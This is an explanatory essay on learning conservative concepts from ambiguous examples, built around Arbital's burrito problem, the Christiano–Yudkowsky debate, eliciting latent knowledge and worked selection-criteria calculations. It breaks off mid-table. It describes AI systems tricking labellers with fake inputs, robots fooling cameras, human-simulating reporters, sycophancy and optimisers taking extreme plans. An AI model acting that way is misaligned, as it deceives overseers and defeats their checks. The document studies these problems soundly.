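# Learning a rule from ambiguous examples: maximum probability, agreement between hypotheses, and conservative concepts

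## Learning a rule from a few examples: the burrito problem

Concept learning means working out a general rule from particular cases. A teacher labels each example as an instance of a concept or not, and the learner has to extend the labels to unlabelled cases. Children do this when they learn the word "dog", and machine-learning systems do it when engineers train them to sort photographs or rate answers. A few examples almost never determine the rule, because many rules fit all the labelled examples but give different labels to other cases. The intended rule is the one the teacher has in mind, usually only one of these, whether or not the teacher could put it into words.

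The problem gets harder when the learner must use a few good and bad examples to produce another good one. It could choose the item it rates most likely to be good, or look for one that counts as good under every reasonable interpretation of the examples. A small numerical example helps show when these two policies lead to the same item and what to do when they don't.

### Rules that fit the same examples

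Someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers questions about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in; 4, 14 and 28 are out. The example comes from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which lists four rules that fit all seven answers. (Arbital was a website of articles on mathematics and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. Its makers conceived it as a successor to Wikipedia and gave it up in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the notice with which the forum LessWrong took over its articles.)

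| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | nine | in | in | out |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | seven | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | four | out | out | out |

These four are a tiny fraction of the rules that fit the labels. Even among just the numbers from 1 to 30, seven have labels and 23 do not. Each of the 23 could be in or out, so 2²³ rules fit, more than eight million. The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* argues more generally that the space of possible concepts is far larger than the space of things. Since all these rules fit the labels equally well, the learner needs some preference of its own to choose among them.

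The usual preference is for the simplest rule, which among these four is "all odd numbers". But that rule also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with 3 and 19 apart from being odd. Arbital proposes also preferring conservative concepts, which are fairly simple rules that cover the positive examples and accept as little else as possible. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" qualifies, and so does "primes from 3 to 19", which is a little more complicated and a little narrower. "Only these four" is the narrowest possible rule, but it isn't simple enough because it just lists the examples.

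A list of four small numbers does not look very complicated, and "prime" is a short description only for a learner that already has the concept. The definition also does not specify how to weigh simplicity against narrowness, so it does not determine which of the two middle rules to choose. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues did not think it was clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether the rules people consider suitably conservative form a natural kind.

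### Five burritos and a sixth

The burrito problem is the same puzzle with something at stake. A hypothetical advanced AI system, built to carry out limited jobs for its users, has to make a real burrito that people can safely eat. The users show the system five burritos and five other objects, and ask for a sixth burrito that is not a molecule-for-molecule copy of any of the five.

Suppose that none of the ten objects contains botulinum toxin. A rule such as "a filling wrapped in a tortilla" separates the five positive examples from the rest. The rule "a filling wrapped in a tortilla, and not poisonous" separates them equally well, but it is longer, and the extra clause changes none of the ten labels. A learner that prefers the simplest rule that fits will therefore leave the clause out. The users can try to correct this by adding a burrito laced with botulinum and labelling it negative,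 but the system may then learn to avoid only botulinum. If they add another with ricin, the system may still allow iodine-131. The users would have to anticipate each danger in advance.

A conservative concept would rely more on the positive examples to exclude bad burritos. All five burritos are free of poison and of many other defects that nobody has thought to list. A rule that accepts only burritos very similar to these five might exclude those defects without anyone naming them. Arbital describes this as a hope, and it depends on what the learner can describe. If its descriptions cover shape and colour but not chemistry, a very narrow rule may still accept a burrito containing ricin while rejecting a harmless one with an unfamiliar filling.

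A rule can be too narrow to be useful. A rule that accepts only the exact molecular configurations of the five burritos is perfectly safe, but it rejects the sixth. It is also extremely long, because it has to specify every configuration. The definition therefore requires the rule to be simple as well as narrow, which keeps it from becoming a list of the examples.

One might think that all this amounts to asking for a classifier that avoids false positives, the cases where it says yes and the right answer is no. A commenter on the Arbital page suggested as much, and another wrote the idea out as a quantity to minimise:

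100(1 − λ) × (false-positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false-negative rate) + λ × (penalty for complexity)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters, and the factor of 100 weights a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. But if the learner measures the false-positive rate on the examples it has, "a filling wrapped in a tortilla" makes no errors, so the penalty is zero and the formula selects the same loose rule as before. The penalty could affect whether the rule accepts poison only if it also covered unlabeled items, for instance by counting everything a rule accepts beyond the examples against it. The reply on the page likewise argues that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the users know nothing about, so the system lacks the information to work out what they meant and has to stay very close to the positive examples instead.

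### Labelling an item and searching for one

A system can use a rule to label or to search. When labelling, it rates an item it is given. When searching, it considers all the items it could make and returns the one with the highest rating. A rule that works well for labelling can still fail for searching.

A rule might be wrong about only one in a million burritos from ordinary kitchens, which would make it excellent for inspecting them. But suppose a system uses the same rule to search every arrangement of matter it can build for the one the rule rates highest. If a poisonous object has the highest rating, the search will return that object every time, no matter how rare the rule's errors are among ordinary burritos.

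Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has to make screwdrivers. Its designers show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, in the simplest case as detailed 3D scans. They want a fairly average screwdriver but may get an extremely tiny one, since tiny screwdrivers can be cheaper and easier to produce and the simplest description of a screwdriver may well include them. Using 20,000 examples instead of ten doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from what the examples cover. The negative examples are objects people already had, while the system's search includes objects that nobody has ever made. Adding strange objects to the training set helps only partly, because people find them hard to label correctly, and the neural networks of 2016 still had further errors of the same kind after training on many of them.

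The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why the top-rated item would be strange, rather than an ordinary item picked at random, in a remark that Taylor and colleagues quote. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. In the screwdriver example, the variables might be the shape of the tip, the ratio of handle to shaft, the hardness of the metal and the overall length. Every screwdriver in the training set had a sensible length, but a rule could fit them all using only the first three variables. Length would then be unconstrained, and any pressure to save material would push it towards zero.

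Arbital's *Edge instantiation* stresses that the problem goes beyond ambiguity. If the rule were only ambiguous, the system might choose at random among the things that count as instances and occasionally surprise its users. A search for the highest score systematically picks extreme instances. The article's example is a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling humans. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because more smiles fit if each is as small as possible. Forbidding that outcome moves the maximum to another extreme, just as a rule against botulinum still permits ricin.

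Russell said "often", and the qualification matters. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the claim is not obviously true when the system has to reach only an ordinary value. A factory system told to make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, while one told to make 15 could apparently just do its job. The post then shows how the problem can return. Let v be the number of widgets and let the system's score be −(v − 15)². Random events disturb production, so the system maximises the expected score, which works out as

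−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Sensible management brings the second term to zero, but the system can keep improving the first by removing any remaining source of chance, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. A modest goal therefore doesn't keep the system's search for plans modest if it still maximises its certainty of having achieved that goal. In a similar case on Arbital, a system only has to fill a cauldron but still prefers a drastic plan that raises its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

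### The burrito and its picture

A system usually observes its examples through cameras and other sensors, so the rule it learns could be about the sensor data or about the objects that cause it. Two burritos can produce identical images even if only one contains poison, and no rule about images, however narrow, can tell them apart. Arbital therefore proposes defining the conservative concept in terms of the causes of the sensor data, meaning the objects in front of the camera as represented in the system's model of the world.

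The distinction may seldom matter for a system that only labels things, since most things that look like food are food, but a system that searches can find the exceptions. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to put a sandwich in a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food arrives. It could fetch a sandwich, or it could hold a printed photograph in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data fit both courses of action. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a similar example, in which "strawberries" and "events that make the user press the button" are very different goals but both classify the training cases correctly.

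Robots have done this on a small scale. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned from people's choices of the better clip in pairs of videos. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano passed on a similar story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn in a comment on the Arbital page about open subproblems. Her robot had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, and it held the block far from the slot in a position that looked slotted on camera. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed that, though this story is hearsay. Both fixes worked because people noticed the problem and knew which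 measurement was missing.

### Three ways to choose an item

The number rules answer yes or no. To compare ways of choosing an item it helps to allow for doubt. A hypothesis is one candidate rule, and it gives each item a probability of being a positive instance. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the idea with an old parable about an army classifier for American and Soviet tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the classifier had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. One hypothesis goes by the type of tank and another by the brightness, and they come apart only on a picture such as an American tank in the sun. (The tank story may be a fable, but Tom Dietterich told the paper's authors of a classifier in his own laboratory that identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.)

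Some hypotheses are more credible than others because they are simpler or predicted the labels better. A hypothesis is plausible if it fits the examples and still has more than a stated share of the total probability after the learner has seen them. The mixture probability of an item is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to it, weighted by each hypothesis's credibility.

The maximum-probability criterion selects the item with the highest mixture probability. It follows Christiano's suggestion in *To me, the most natural way* (2016) that the system should make the thing "maximally likely to be a burrito". Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as conservatism and mentioned an alternative, to "fit all of those hypotheses well". The overlap criterion is one way to make his phrase precise. It selects the item to which the largest number of plausible hypotheses give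 a probability above a set level. The worst-case criterion scores each item by the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and selects the item with the highest score.

The criteria differ in how much one hypothesis's rejection of an item counts. In the mixture, a very high rating from a credible hypothesis can make up for a rejection by a less credible one. The overlap criterion counts how many plausible hypotheses accept an item, regardless of how credible each one is. Under the worst-case criterion, a single low rating is enough to give an item a low score, so the results depend heavily on which hypotheses count as plausible. If "only these five burritos" counts as plausible, every new burrito has a worst case of zero and the criterion can no longer rank them. That hypothesis doesn't change how the other two criteria rank new burritos, because it lowers all their scores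 equally.

None of the three approaches can make up for a missing hypothesis. If every hypothesis on the list ignores poison, a burrito with ricin in it can get the same ratings as one without, and then the two burritos also have the same averages, votes and worst cases. Christiano said that his own suggestion and the conservative approach both need a good distribution over what it means to be a burrito.

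## The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano posted his suggestion under Arbital's burrito passage on 16 March 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied. Both wanted to avoid a system that learns a single rule for scoring how burrito-like something is and then makes whatever scores highest, because the result might not resemble any burrito anyone has eaten. Christiano wanted the system to remain uncertain about what "burrito" means and to make the thing most likely to be one.

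The change matters because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a degree of resemblance need not have an upper limit. An ordinary burrito counts as a burrito under almost every meaning the word could have, so its probability is close to 1. A stranger item can gain little by comparison, and it loses probability under every meaning it fails to satisfy. If the system's uncertainty is realistic, the most probable burrito should therefore be one that hardly anybody would dispute, without any separate requirement to be cautious.

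### A burrito fresher than any example

Yudkowsky did not find it obvious that this amounts to conservatism. He imagined negative examples that include stale burritos and positive examples that are fresh. A system that learns the simplest rule separating them may raise the probability of "burrito" by removing every trace of staleness, and may then keep moving along whatever dimension separated the two groups.

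He left the dimension unspecified, but moisture will do as an illustration. Stale tortillas are dry and fresh ones are moist, so moisture predicts the label. If the learned probability keeps climbing with moisture, the system's best burrito is a tortilla dissolving in a bowl of water. The ceiling at 1 doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a probability can approach 1 indefinitely without reaching it. Each extra drop of water may still buy a tiny increase, and a system that searches for the maximum will take it. (Animals trained to tell two stimuli apart can show a similar pattern, which psychologists call peak shift.)

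However, this example concerns a system with one rule, while Christiano had proposed a distribution over many rules. Yudkowsky recognized this difference and allowed that a mixture might correct the fault automatically if one of its hypotheses were that a burrito can't be too fresh, but again he did not think this was obvious.

The correction works only if the mixture contains such a hypothesis. It also depends on how steeply the other hypotheses are still rising when a burrito is as fresh as the examples. If they have levelled off at that point, extra freshness gains almost nothing, and even a slight suspicion that burritos can be too fresh will stop the system from seeking more. If they are still climbing steeply, the same suspicion may not be enough. The stale burritos therefore show that Christiano's proposal needs hypotheses about directions in which the examples never went wrong, but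 they do not refute it.

A conservative concept handles the case more directly. The five good burritos span a range of moisture, so a narrow rule sets both an upper and a lower limit, even if nobody ever imagined a burrito that was too wet. But Yudkowsky's alternative has a milder version of the same problem. If the system searches within the narrow rule for the cheapest or largest burrito, it may still choose one at the limit of what the rule allows. Arbital acknowledges that even a fairly simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances, and that a system that optimises hard enough might find them.

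### An object that convinces the labeller

In Yudkowsky's other, stranger example, the system might learn to model the people who classify the burritos, and then present them with a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito. He described this as a rough attempt to point at an underlying difference between drawing a simple concept that is conservatively narrow and learning a probabilistic rule and then maximising it.

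One hypothesis in the example is that an item is positive whenever the labellers would call it positive. A person can refute "moister is better" by labelling one soggy burrito negative, but no label from the same people can count against a hypothesis that correctly predicts their labels. If they make a mistake, for example by approving a burrito with an undetectable poison, the labeller hypothesis predicts their label and the intended rule does not. In a learner that updates its hypotheses by probability theory, each such mistake multiplies the probability of the labeller hypothesis relative to that of the intended rule.

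The mixture will choose the weird object only if the labeller hypothesis has almost all the credibility, or if the learner never had another hypothesis. People are already nearly certain that an ordinary burrito is a burrito, so the object can score only slightly higher under the labeller hypothesis, and it scores much lower under every hypothesis about actual food. The overlap criterion would reject the object as long as several hypotheses about food remained plausible, but it too would fail once only the labeller hypothesis was left.

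Both of Yudkowsky's examples thus depend on which hypotheses the system considers, and he said something similar himself. He wrote that a system with "sufficient imagination" to consider many hypotheses might implement conservatism by trying to fit all of them well, and that even maximising the mixture might be conservative in practice. He had moved from doubting that the two approaches mean the same thing to asking which would be easier to build. For systems that are powerful learners but not far beyond human ability, he thought making the learner conservative directly might be easier than having it maximise a probability over many hypotheses.

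There is a reasonable case for this. A mixture needs some hypothesis under which too much moisture is bad, another under which ricin is bad, and so on for each dimension along which the search could go wrong. A preference for staying near the positive examples covers many of those dimensions at once. But a builder still has to define "near", whereas a mixture at least comes with the ordinary rules of probability. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky offered an experiment in the exchange, so the engineering claim was a judgement about what future learners would be like.

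### A judge that people can run

In a comment three days later, Christiano (2016) wrote that it seemed critical to distinguish two hopes. One is that a system will extend the concept of a burrito to new data in the intended way, and he felt hopeless about that. Alternatively, people could define a burrito as whatever a certain burrito-identifier, a process they can actually run, would accept given enough time. They would then only have to hope that the system doesn't make mistakes about the identifier's verdicts.

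With such a judge available, he argued, caution comes from the learner's own interests. The argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward:

1. The system receives a high reward when the judge accepts its burrito.
2. Some items are borderline, and the system can't be sure that the judge will accept them.
3. Other items are definitely burritos, and by assumption the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn.
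4. A system that has learned this concept can earn a high reward by making only those items.

So if the concept is easy to learn, its existence alone suggests that the learner will behave well. Researchers would not need to build conservatism in, though studying conservative concepts might help them understand what the learner is doing.

The step from the third point to the fourth requires reward to depend only on acceptance. If the system is also rewarded for saving money or time, it may choose a cheap burrito with a 95% chance of passing over an expensive one that is certain to pass. How cautious it becomes then depends on the penalty for a rejection, which the designers have to set. The system also has to learn what the judge rejects, partly by making things that get rejected. Those mistakes are harmless when the judge inspects burritos before anyone eats them, but Christiano's argument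 is much less reassuring about a system whose early mistakes would do damage.

The comment also makes his 16 March proposal easier to understand. Learning a probability distribution over "what it means to be a burrito" from ten examples seems to need exactly the kind of generalisation he felt hopeless about, but it doesn't if the distribution is over what the judge would say. This reading changes the labeller objection. "Whatever the labellers would accept" is an unwanted rival to the intended rule when people learn a concept from examples, but it is the intended rule when a judge defines the concept. An object that tricks the judge into certainty is then a burrito by definition, so the only protection against such objects is to make the judge hard to trick.

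Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Christiano was assuming an inviolable machine for rating burritos, one that would detect even poisons unknown to the builders and that the system couldn't short-circuit by seizing control of its own reward. He also thought that generalising conservatively from sample burritos was a much simpler problem than defining an ideal criterion, which would have to cover all the poisons that people could detect given enough computing power. He suspected that such a criterion would need something like an ideal advisor theory, a philosophical account on which the right answer is the one that better-informed versions of ourselves would give.

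Yudkowsky compared what he took Christiano to be saying with the claim that predicting the moves of a top-ranked professional Go player is easier than generating moves of the same quality. This seemed clearly false to him, so he assumed that he had misunderstood. The comparison does identify a real difficulty, since someone who could predict every move of a top professional could also play like one. But Christiano's learner only needs to find some items about which the verdict isn't in doubt, just as a weak player can predict a professional's reply to an obvious threat without being able to predict most of the game. Whether this is enough depends on the task. Many items are clearly burritos, but a system asked for a new kind of drug might find that nothing useful is definitely safe.

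### How strong the judge has to be

Christiano answered that the key question was whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be tough to build. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, though he was "certainly not sure", and he took Yudkowsky to believe the opposite.

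He made the modest advantage plausible with some arithmetic. The judge doesn't have to inspect every burrito. If it inspects each one with a probability of 1%, it can use 50 times the resources of the producer. Say that making a burrito costs one unit of computation. An inspection then costs 50 units, but the average cost of inspection per burrito is

0.01 × 50 = 0.5

The total rises from 1 unit to 1.5, which is a modest price for a judge with so much more to work with.

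Rare inspections have to come with large penalties if they are to discourage shortcuts. Suppose that a shortcut saves the system an amount g, and that the judge would detect it in any inspection and impose a penalty P. The system does better without the shortcut only if

0.01 × P > g

so the penalty has to be more than 100 times the saving. A designer can arrange that in training, where reward is just a number. Outside training the sampling rate matters in another way. If the system makes a single poisonous burrito, there is a 99% chance that nobody inspects it. Christiano's figures therefore show that a strong judge could be affordable as a source of training signals. They don't show that the same arrangement would catch a rare disaster.

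The factor of 50 also measures resources, which may not give the judge the knowledge it lacks. A judge with fifty times the computing power might run many more chemical tests and still have no test for a poison that only the producer has worked out. Christiano himself doubted that people could simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito, but he expected that they could find some strategy that lets the judge win. He called finding one the biggest open problem for his approach.

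Christiano objected to Yudkowsky treating mistakes as a separate problem that needs conservative concepts. Given a good judge, the case for leaving mistakes to the learning algorithm seemed "quite strong" to him, and he didn't think Yudkowsky had really made a case against this. He found Yudkowsky's hope of generalising from examples defensible, though he disagreed with it. He also thought it defensible to worry about whether anyone could build a good enough judge, since even on his own optimistic view this would require solving several big research problems.

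That criticism is fair, but it applies only once a good judge exists. Conservative concepts were meant for people who have only five example burritos and no such judge. Much of the disagreement about conservatism is therefore about which of these situations the designers of advanced systems will face.

### A penalty for false positives

Another Arbital discussion, below the article on conservative concepts, addressed the same issue without a judge and produced the formula with a hundredfold penalty for false positives. The archived thread does not show who wrote each comment, but the comment containing the formula credits the idea to "Eric and EY". EY is evidently Yudkowsky, so presumably Eric asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives, and Yudkowsky gave the answer about ambiguities in the training data that the users don't know about. An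 unidentified third person wrote the formula.

Yudkowsky objected that Eric's description was too uninformative, since every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives. A useful proposal has to specify how. The questioner replied that a designer can accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives, and that if generic techniques for doing this already exist, one might expect them to find a conservative boundary by default. This resembles Christiano's view that ordinary learning would produce the needed caution.

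The trade-off is real, but a penalty on false positives cannot steer the system away from poisonous burritos when none of the labelled objects is poisonous. The penalty is more useful in Christiano's arrangement because the judge also labels the burritos that the system makes. Each poisonous burrito the judge detects becomes a new negative example in the region where the system's search went wrong. Defining conservatism as the avoidance of false positives is therefore nearly adequate when a reliable judge keeps supplying labels, but inadequate when people have only the original examples.

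Another suggestion in the thread was that classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail, may be learning more conservative boundaries. Adversarial training also works by adding labels where the classifier is wrong. The person who wrote the formula thought that conservative concepts could differ from penalised classifiers only in detecting ambiguity. They mentioned KWIK learning ("knows what it knows"), in which the learner may answer "I don't know" but must otherwise be accurate.

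Christiano also had a view on detecting ambiguity. Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* considers a learner that has mistaken bright pictures for pictures of tanks and tries to resolve its doubts by questioning the user. It might show the user random patterns of intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't understand what the learner is doing, correctly says that none of them is a tank, and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures contain tanks. The answers have only helped it refine the wrong rule, because it hasn't noticed that the user could have meant something other than brightness.

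In a comment on that page, Christiano wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner should be able to work this out, for instance by predicting what a person would say about two proposed classifications of a new picture. He therefore saw the question as one of motivation rather than ability to generalise. He wanted systems to respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification. His answer is plausible for tanks, since people can recognise them. But a system that can predict what people would say could also use those predictions to tell them what they expect to hear.

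### Answering truthfully and predicting what people believe

That possibility became the subject of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The problem is how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't determine the answer from what they observe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problem by describing two ways a model might answer questions. A "direct translator" faithfully reports what the model represents internally. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence available.

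Suppose a model predicts everything that happens in a kitchen, including the chemistry, and a reporter is trained to answer questions about the kitchen. The trainers ask whether each burrito is safe to eat and reward the answers they believe are correct. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer for every burrito the trainers understand completely, so training on those burritos can't distinguish them. If a burrito contains a poison that the model represents but people can't detect, the direct translator reports that it is unsafe and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the trainers unknowingly included such a burrito and labelled it safe, the human simulator would fit their labels better.

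This is Yudkowsky's labeller objection with two changes. An ordinary-looking burrito with a hidden defect is enough, so the system no longer has to construct a bizarre object. The failure also affects the system's answers as well as its actions, so people can't avoid it by asking whether the burrito is really safe. More careful labelling helps only with the defects that careful people can find.

The criteria for choosing under ambiguity still apply. If the learner kept both reporters as plausible hypotheses and approved a burrito only when both classified it as safe, the direct translator could lead the learner to reject a burrito with hidden poison, whatever the human simulator reported. This protection fails if training yields only a human simulator, or if mistaken labels have lowered the direct translator's probability below the threshold for plausibility.

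There is some evidence that models contain the knowledge a direct translator would need. Harris and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who found that a model's internal states can predict whether a generated claim is true even when the text is misleading, and Burns and colleagues (2022), who found directions in those states related to truth without direct supervision. But researchers can check such findings only on claims they already know to be true or false. A well-informed person's beliefs about those claims match the truth, so success on them doesn't establish that a method would report a fact that no person could discover.

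Another hope is that truthfulness is the easier pattern to learn. Harris and colleagues point to experiments from 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some but not all of the weaker models' errors without seeing the right answers, and did so more reliably when they had first received unsupervised training related to the task. Harris and colleagues think systematic errors are the most likely to persist, because a simple but wrong rule can then account for many of the labels. Their standard example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user.

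In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to keep flawed feedback from teaching models such habits. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. developed inoculation prompting in 2025. The training prompt explicitly justifies the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with that prompt and not with ordinary use. Harris et al. attach to each training example a description of the evaluator who rewarded it. At deployment they describe a better evaluator than any the model met in training, and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

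They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, with sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer and the model had to output whether it was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training:

| The user's answer | Model calls it correct | Model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
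| Wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, the model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for rejecting it. If s averages 1, as it would with evenly spread draws, a model that can't see s has no reason to prefer either response. With an accurate label, it can learn to agree with suggestible evaluators and correct strict ones. The researchers then deployed the model with a label of 0%, a value outside the training range that describes an evaluator who gives no credit for mistaken agreement.

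Over nine training runs, models trained with accurate labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. Their accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4% respectively. In six of the nine runs these models learned to follow the labels, and in the other three they remained sycophantic.

In another experiment the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing labeled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so accurate labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The grader came from the same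 family of models as the one that wrote the training texts, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

This method relies on what Christiano's second comment called intended generalisation, which he felt hopeless about. Nobody can run the ideal evaluator described in the deployment label, so the model has to extend a pattern beyond the evaluators it has encountered. Yudkowsky's system did the same with freshness, but extended the pattern too far. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers could do the sums themselves, so they could tell that most of the models had extended the pattern correctly.

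## Calculations: highest average probability, widest agreement and worst case

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a system would find if it averaged many hypotheses and then searched for the item with the highest average. With three or four hypotheses and a few items, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The examples below use made-up weights and scores, except for one about counting rules, which uses published figures. They show what makes the three criteria lead to the same choice or different ones, but not how often either happens in a trained system.

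### The formulas

A learner has n hypotheses. Hypothesis i gives item x a probability pᵢ(x) of being a positive instance. Its weight wᵢ is the probability that the learner gives the hypothesis itself after seeing the examples, and the weights add up to 1. The maximum-probability criterion selects the item with the highest mixture probability:

M(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The other two criteria first discard every hypothesis whose weight is not above a cutoff c. The overlap criterion also needs a level t at which a hypothesis counts as accepting an item. The two criteria select the items with the highest values of

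O(x) = the number of remaining hypotheses with pᵢ(x) > t

W(x) = the lowest pᵢ(x) among the remaining hypotheses

M uses all the weights. O and W use them only to filter the hypotheses, and after that a hypothesis with 6% of the weight counts as much as one with 60%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the difference between averaging and the worst case with a committee of wise people. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their forecasts of harm gives each member an equal vote, so the majority may outvote the member who is right. Using the highest forecast avoids this, because the true risk can't be higher. (The highest forecast of harm corresponds to the lowest score in W.) The drawback is that one overly pessimistic member can veto everything.

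### Yes-or-no rules

The four number rules from the burrito discussion answer only yes or no, so every pᵢ(x) is 1 or 0. Suppose "all odd numbers" has a weight of 0.60, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" has 0.25, "primes from 3 to 19" has 0.14 and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" has 0.01. Then

M(7) = 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.99

M(9) = 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85

M(21) = 0.60

The best new numbers are 7, 11 and 17, which tie. The criterion ranks 21 lower, even though the most credible rule accepts it and has more than half the weight. So in this example Christiano's suggestion produces caution without a separate instruction to be cautious. A system that used only the most credible rule would have no reason to choose 7 over 21 or 9⁹⁹⁹. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, calls this shortcut a plug-in estimate and notes that it approximates the average well only when one hypothesis has nearly all the weight.

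When each rule either accepts or rejects an item, the item's mixture probability is the total weight of the rules that accept it. This total is the overlap with each rule weighted by its credibility, so the item with the highest mixture probability also has the most weighted agreement.

The plain count O is three, two and one for the three numbers. It ranks them the same way only because these rules are nested, so every number that satisfies a narrower rule also satisfies the wider ones. With other rules, the two rankings can differ. If one item satisfies a single rule with a weight of 0.6 and another satisfies two rules with weights of 0.2 each, the first has the higher mixture probability but the second has the higher count.

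If the system may return copies, its best answer is always a training example. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 each score 1.00, because every rule that fits the labels has to accept them. This is why Arbital asks for a sixth burrito that isn't identical to the first five. But a burrito with one grain of rice moved would still be allowed, and it would satisfy almost any rule that the original satisfies. M includes no bonus for being different from the examples, so a user who wants variety has to ask for it, and this moves the search away from the safest items.

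### Freshness on a scale

Yudkowsky's stale burritos need graded rules. Put freshness f on a scale from 0 to 10 and suppose there are two hypotheses. "Fresher is better" follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and approaches 1 without reaching it:

L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(f − 3.5)))

The curve passes through 0.5 at a freshness of 3.5, and k sets how steep it is there. The other hypothesis, a band rule, gives a burrito a probability of 0.95 if its freshness is between 4.5 and 7, and 0.05 otherwise.

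Let w be the weight of the band rule. Inside the band the curve is still rising, so the best burrito there has a freshness of 7. Outside the band the best is 10. Moving from 7 to 10 gains a little on the curve and loses 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on the band rule, so the maximum stays at 7 if

0.90 × w > (1 − w) × (L(10) − L(7))

| Slope k | L(7) | L(10) | Weight the band rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99909 | 0.999998 | about 0.1% |
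| 0.5 | 0.852 | 0.963 | about 11% |

A suspicion of one in a thousand that burritos can be too fresh is enough to stop the search with the steep curve, but it has to be about a hundred times stronger with the gentle curve. A learner would tend to get a gentle curve from noisy labels, so noisy labels make the runaway that worried Yudkowsky more likely, both because they leave more to gain from going further and because they make it harder to learn where to stop.

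The result is still a burrito at the edge of what the band rule allows. If the real limit is 6.8, people will reject it. We can reduce this risk by representing uncertainty about the limit with five bands instead of one, whose upper ends are at 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. Each band gets a tenth of the total weight, and the steep curve gets the remaining half. Moving from 6 to 6.5 now loses 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, because one of the five bands has ended, and gains only 0.5 × 0.0042 = 0.0021 on the curve. The maximum moves to 6, which is at the edge of the strictest band but well inside the other four.

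For the single band, with the steep curve and a level of 0.8, both hypotheses accept every freshness from 4.5 to 7, so O does not favor the edge. W is also flat, at 0.95, from about 5 to 7. Either criterion leaves a range of equally good burritos, and the choice among them depends on how the system breaks ties. If it breaks them by cost, it may still choose an edge. With the gentle curve, W is highest at exactly 7, the same edge that M selects.

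The cutoff can make the worst-case criterion less cautious than the maximum-probability criterion. Suppose the band rule has 1% of the weight, the curve is steep, and the cutoff is 5%. The maximum-probability criterion stops at 7, because a weight of only 0.1% on the band rule is enough to make it stop there. The worst-case criterion ignores the band rule, which is below the cutoff, and goes to 10 based on the curve alone.

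### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose three hypotheses with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rate two items:

| | Hypothesis 1 (0.5) | Hypothesis 2 (0.3) | Hypothesis 3 (0.2) | M | O at t = 0.8 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
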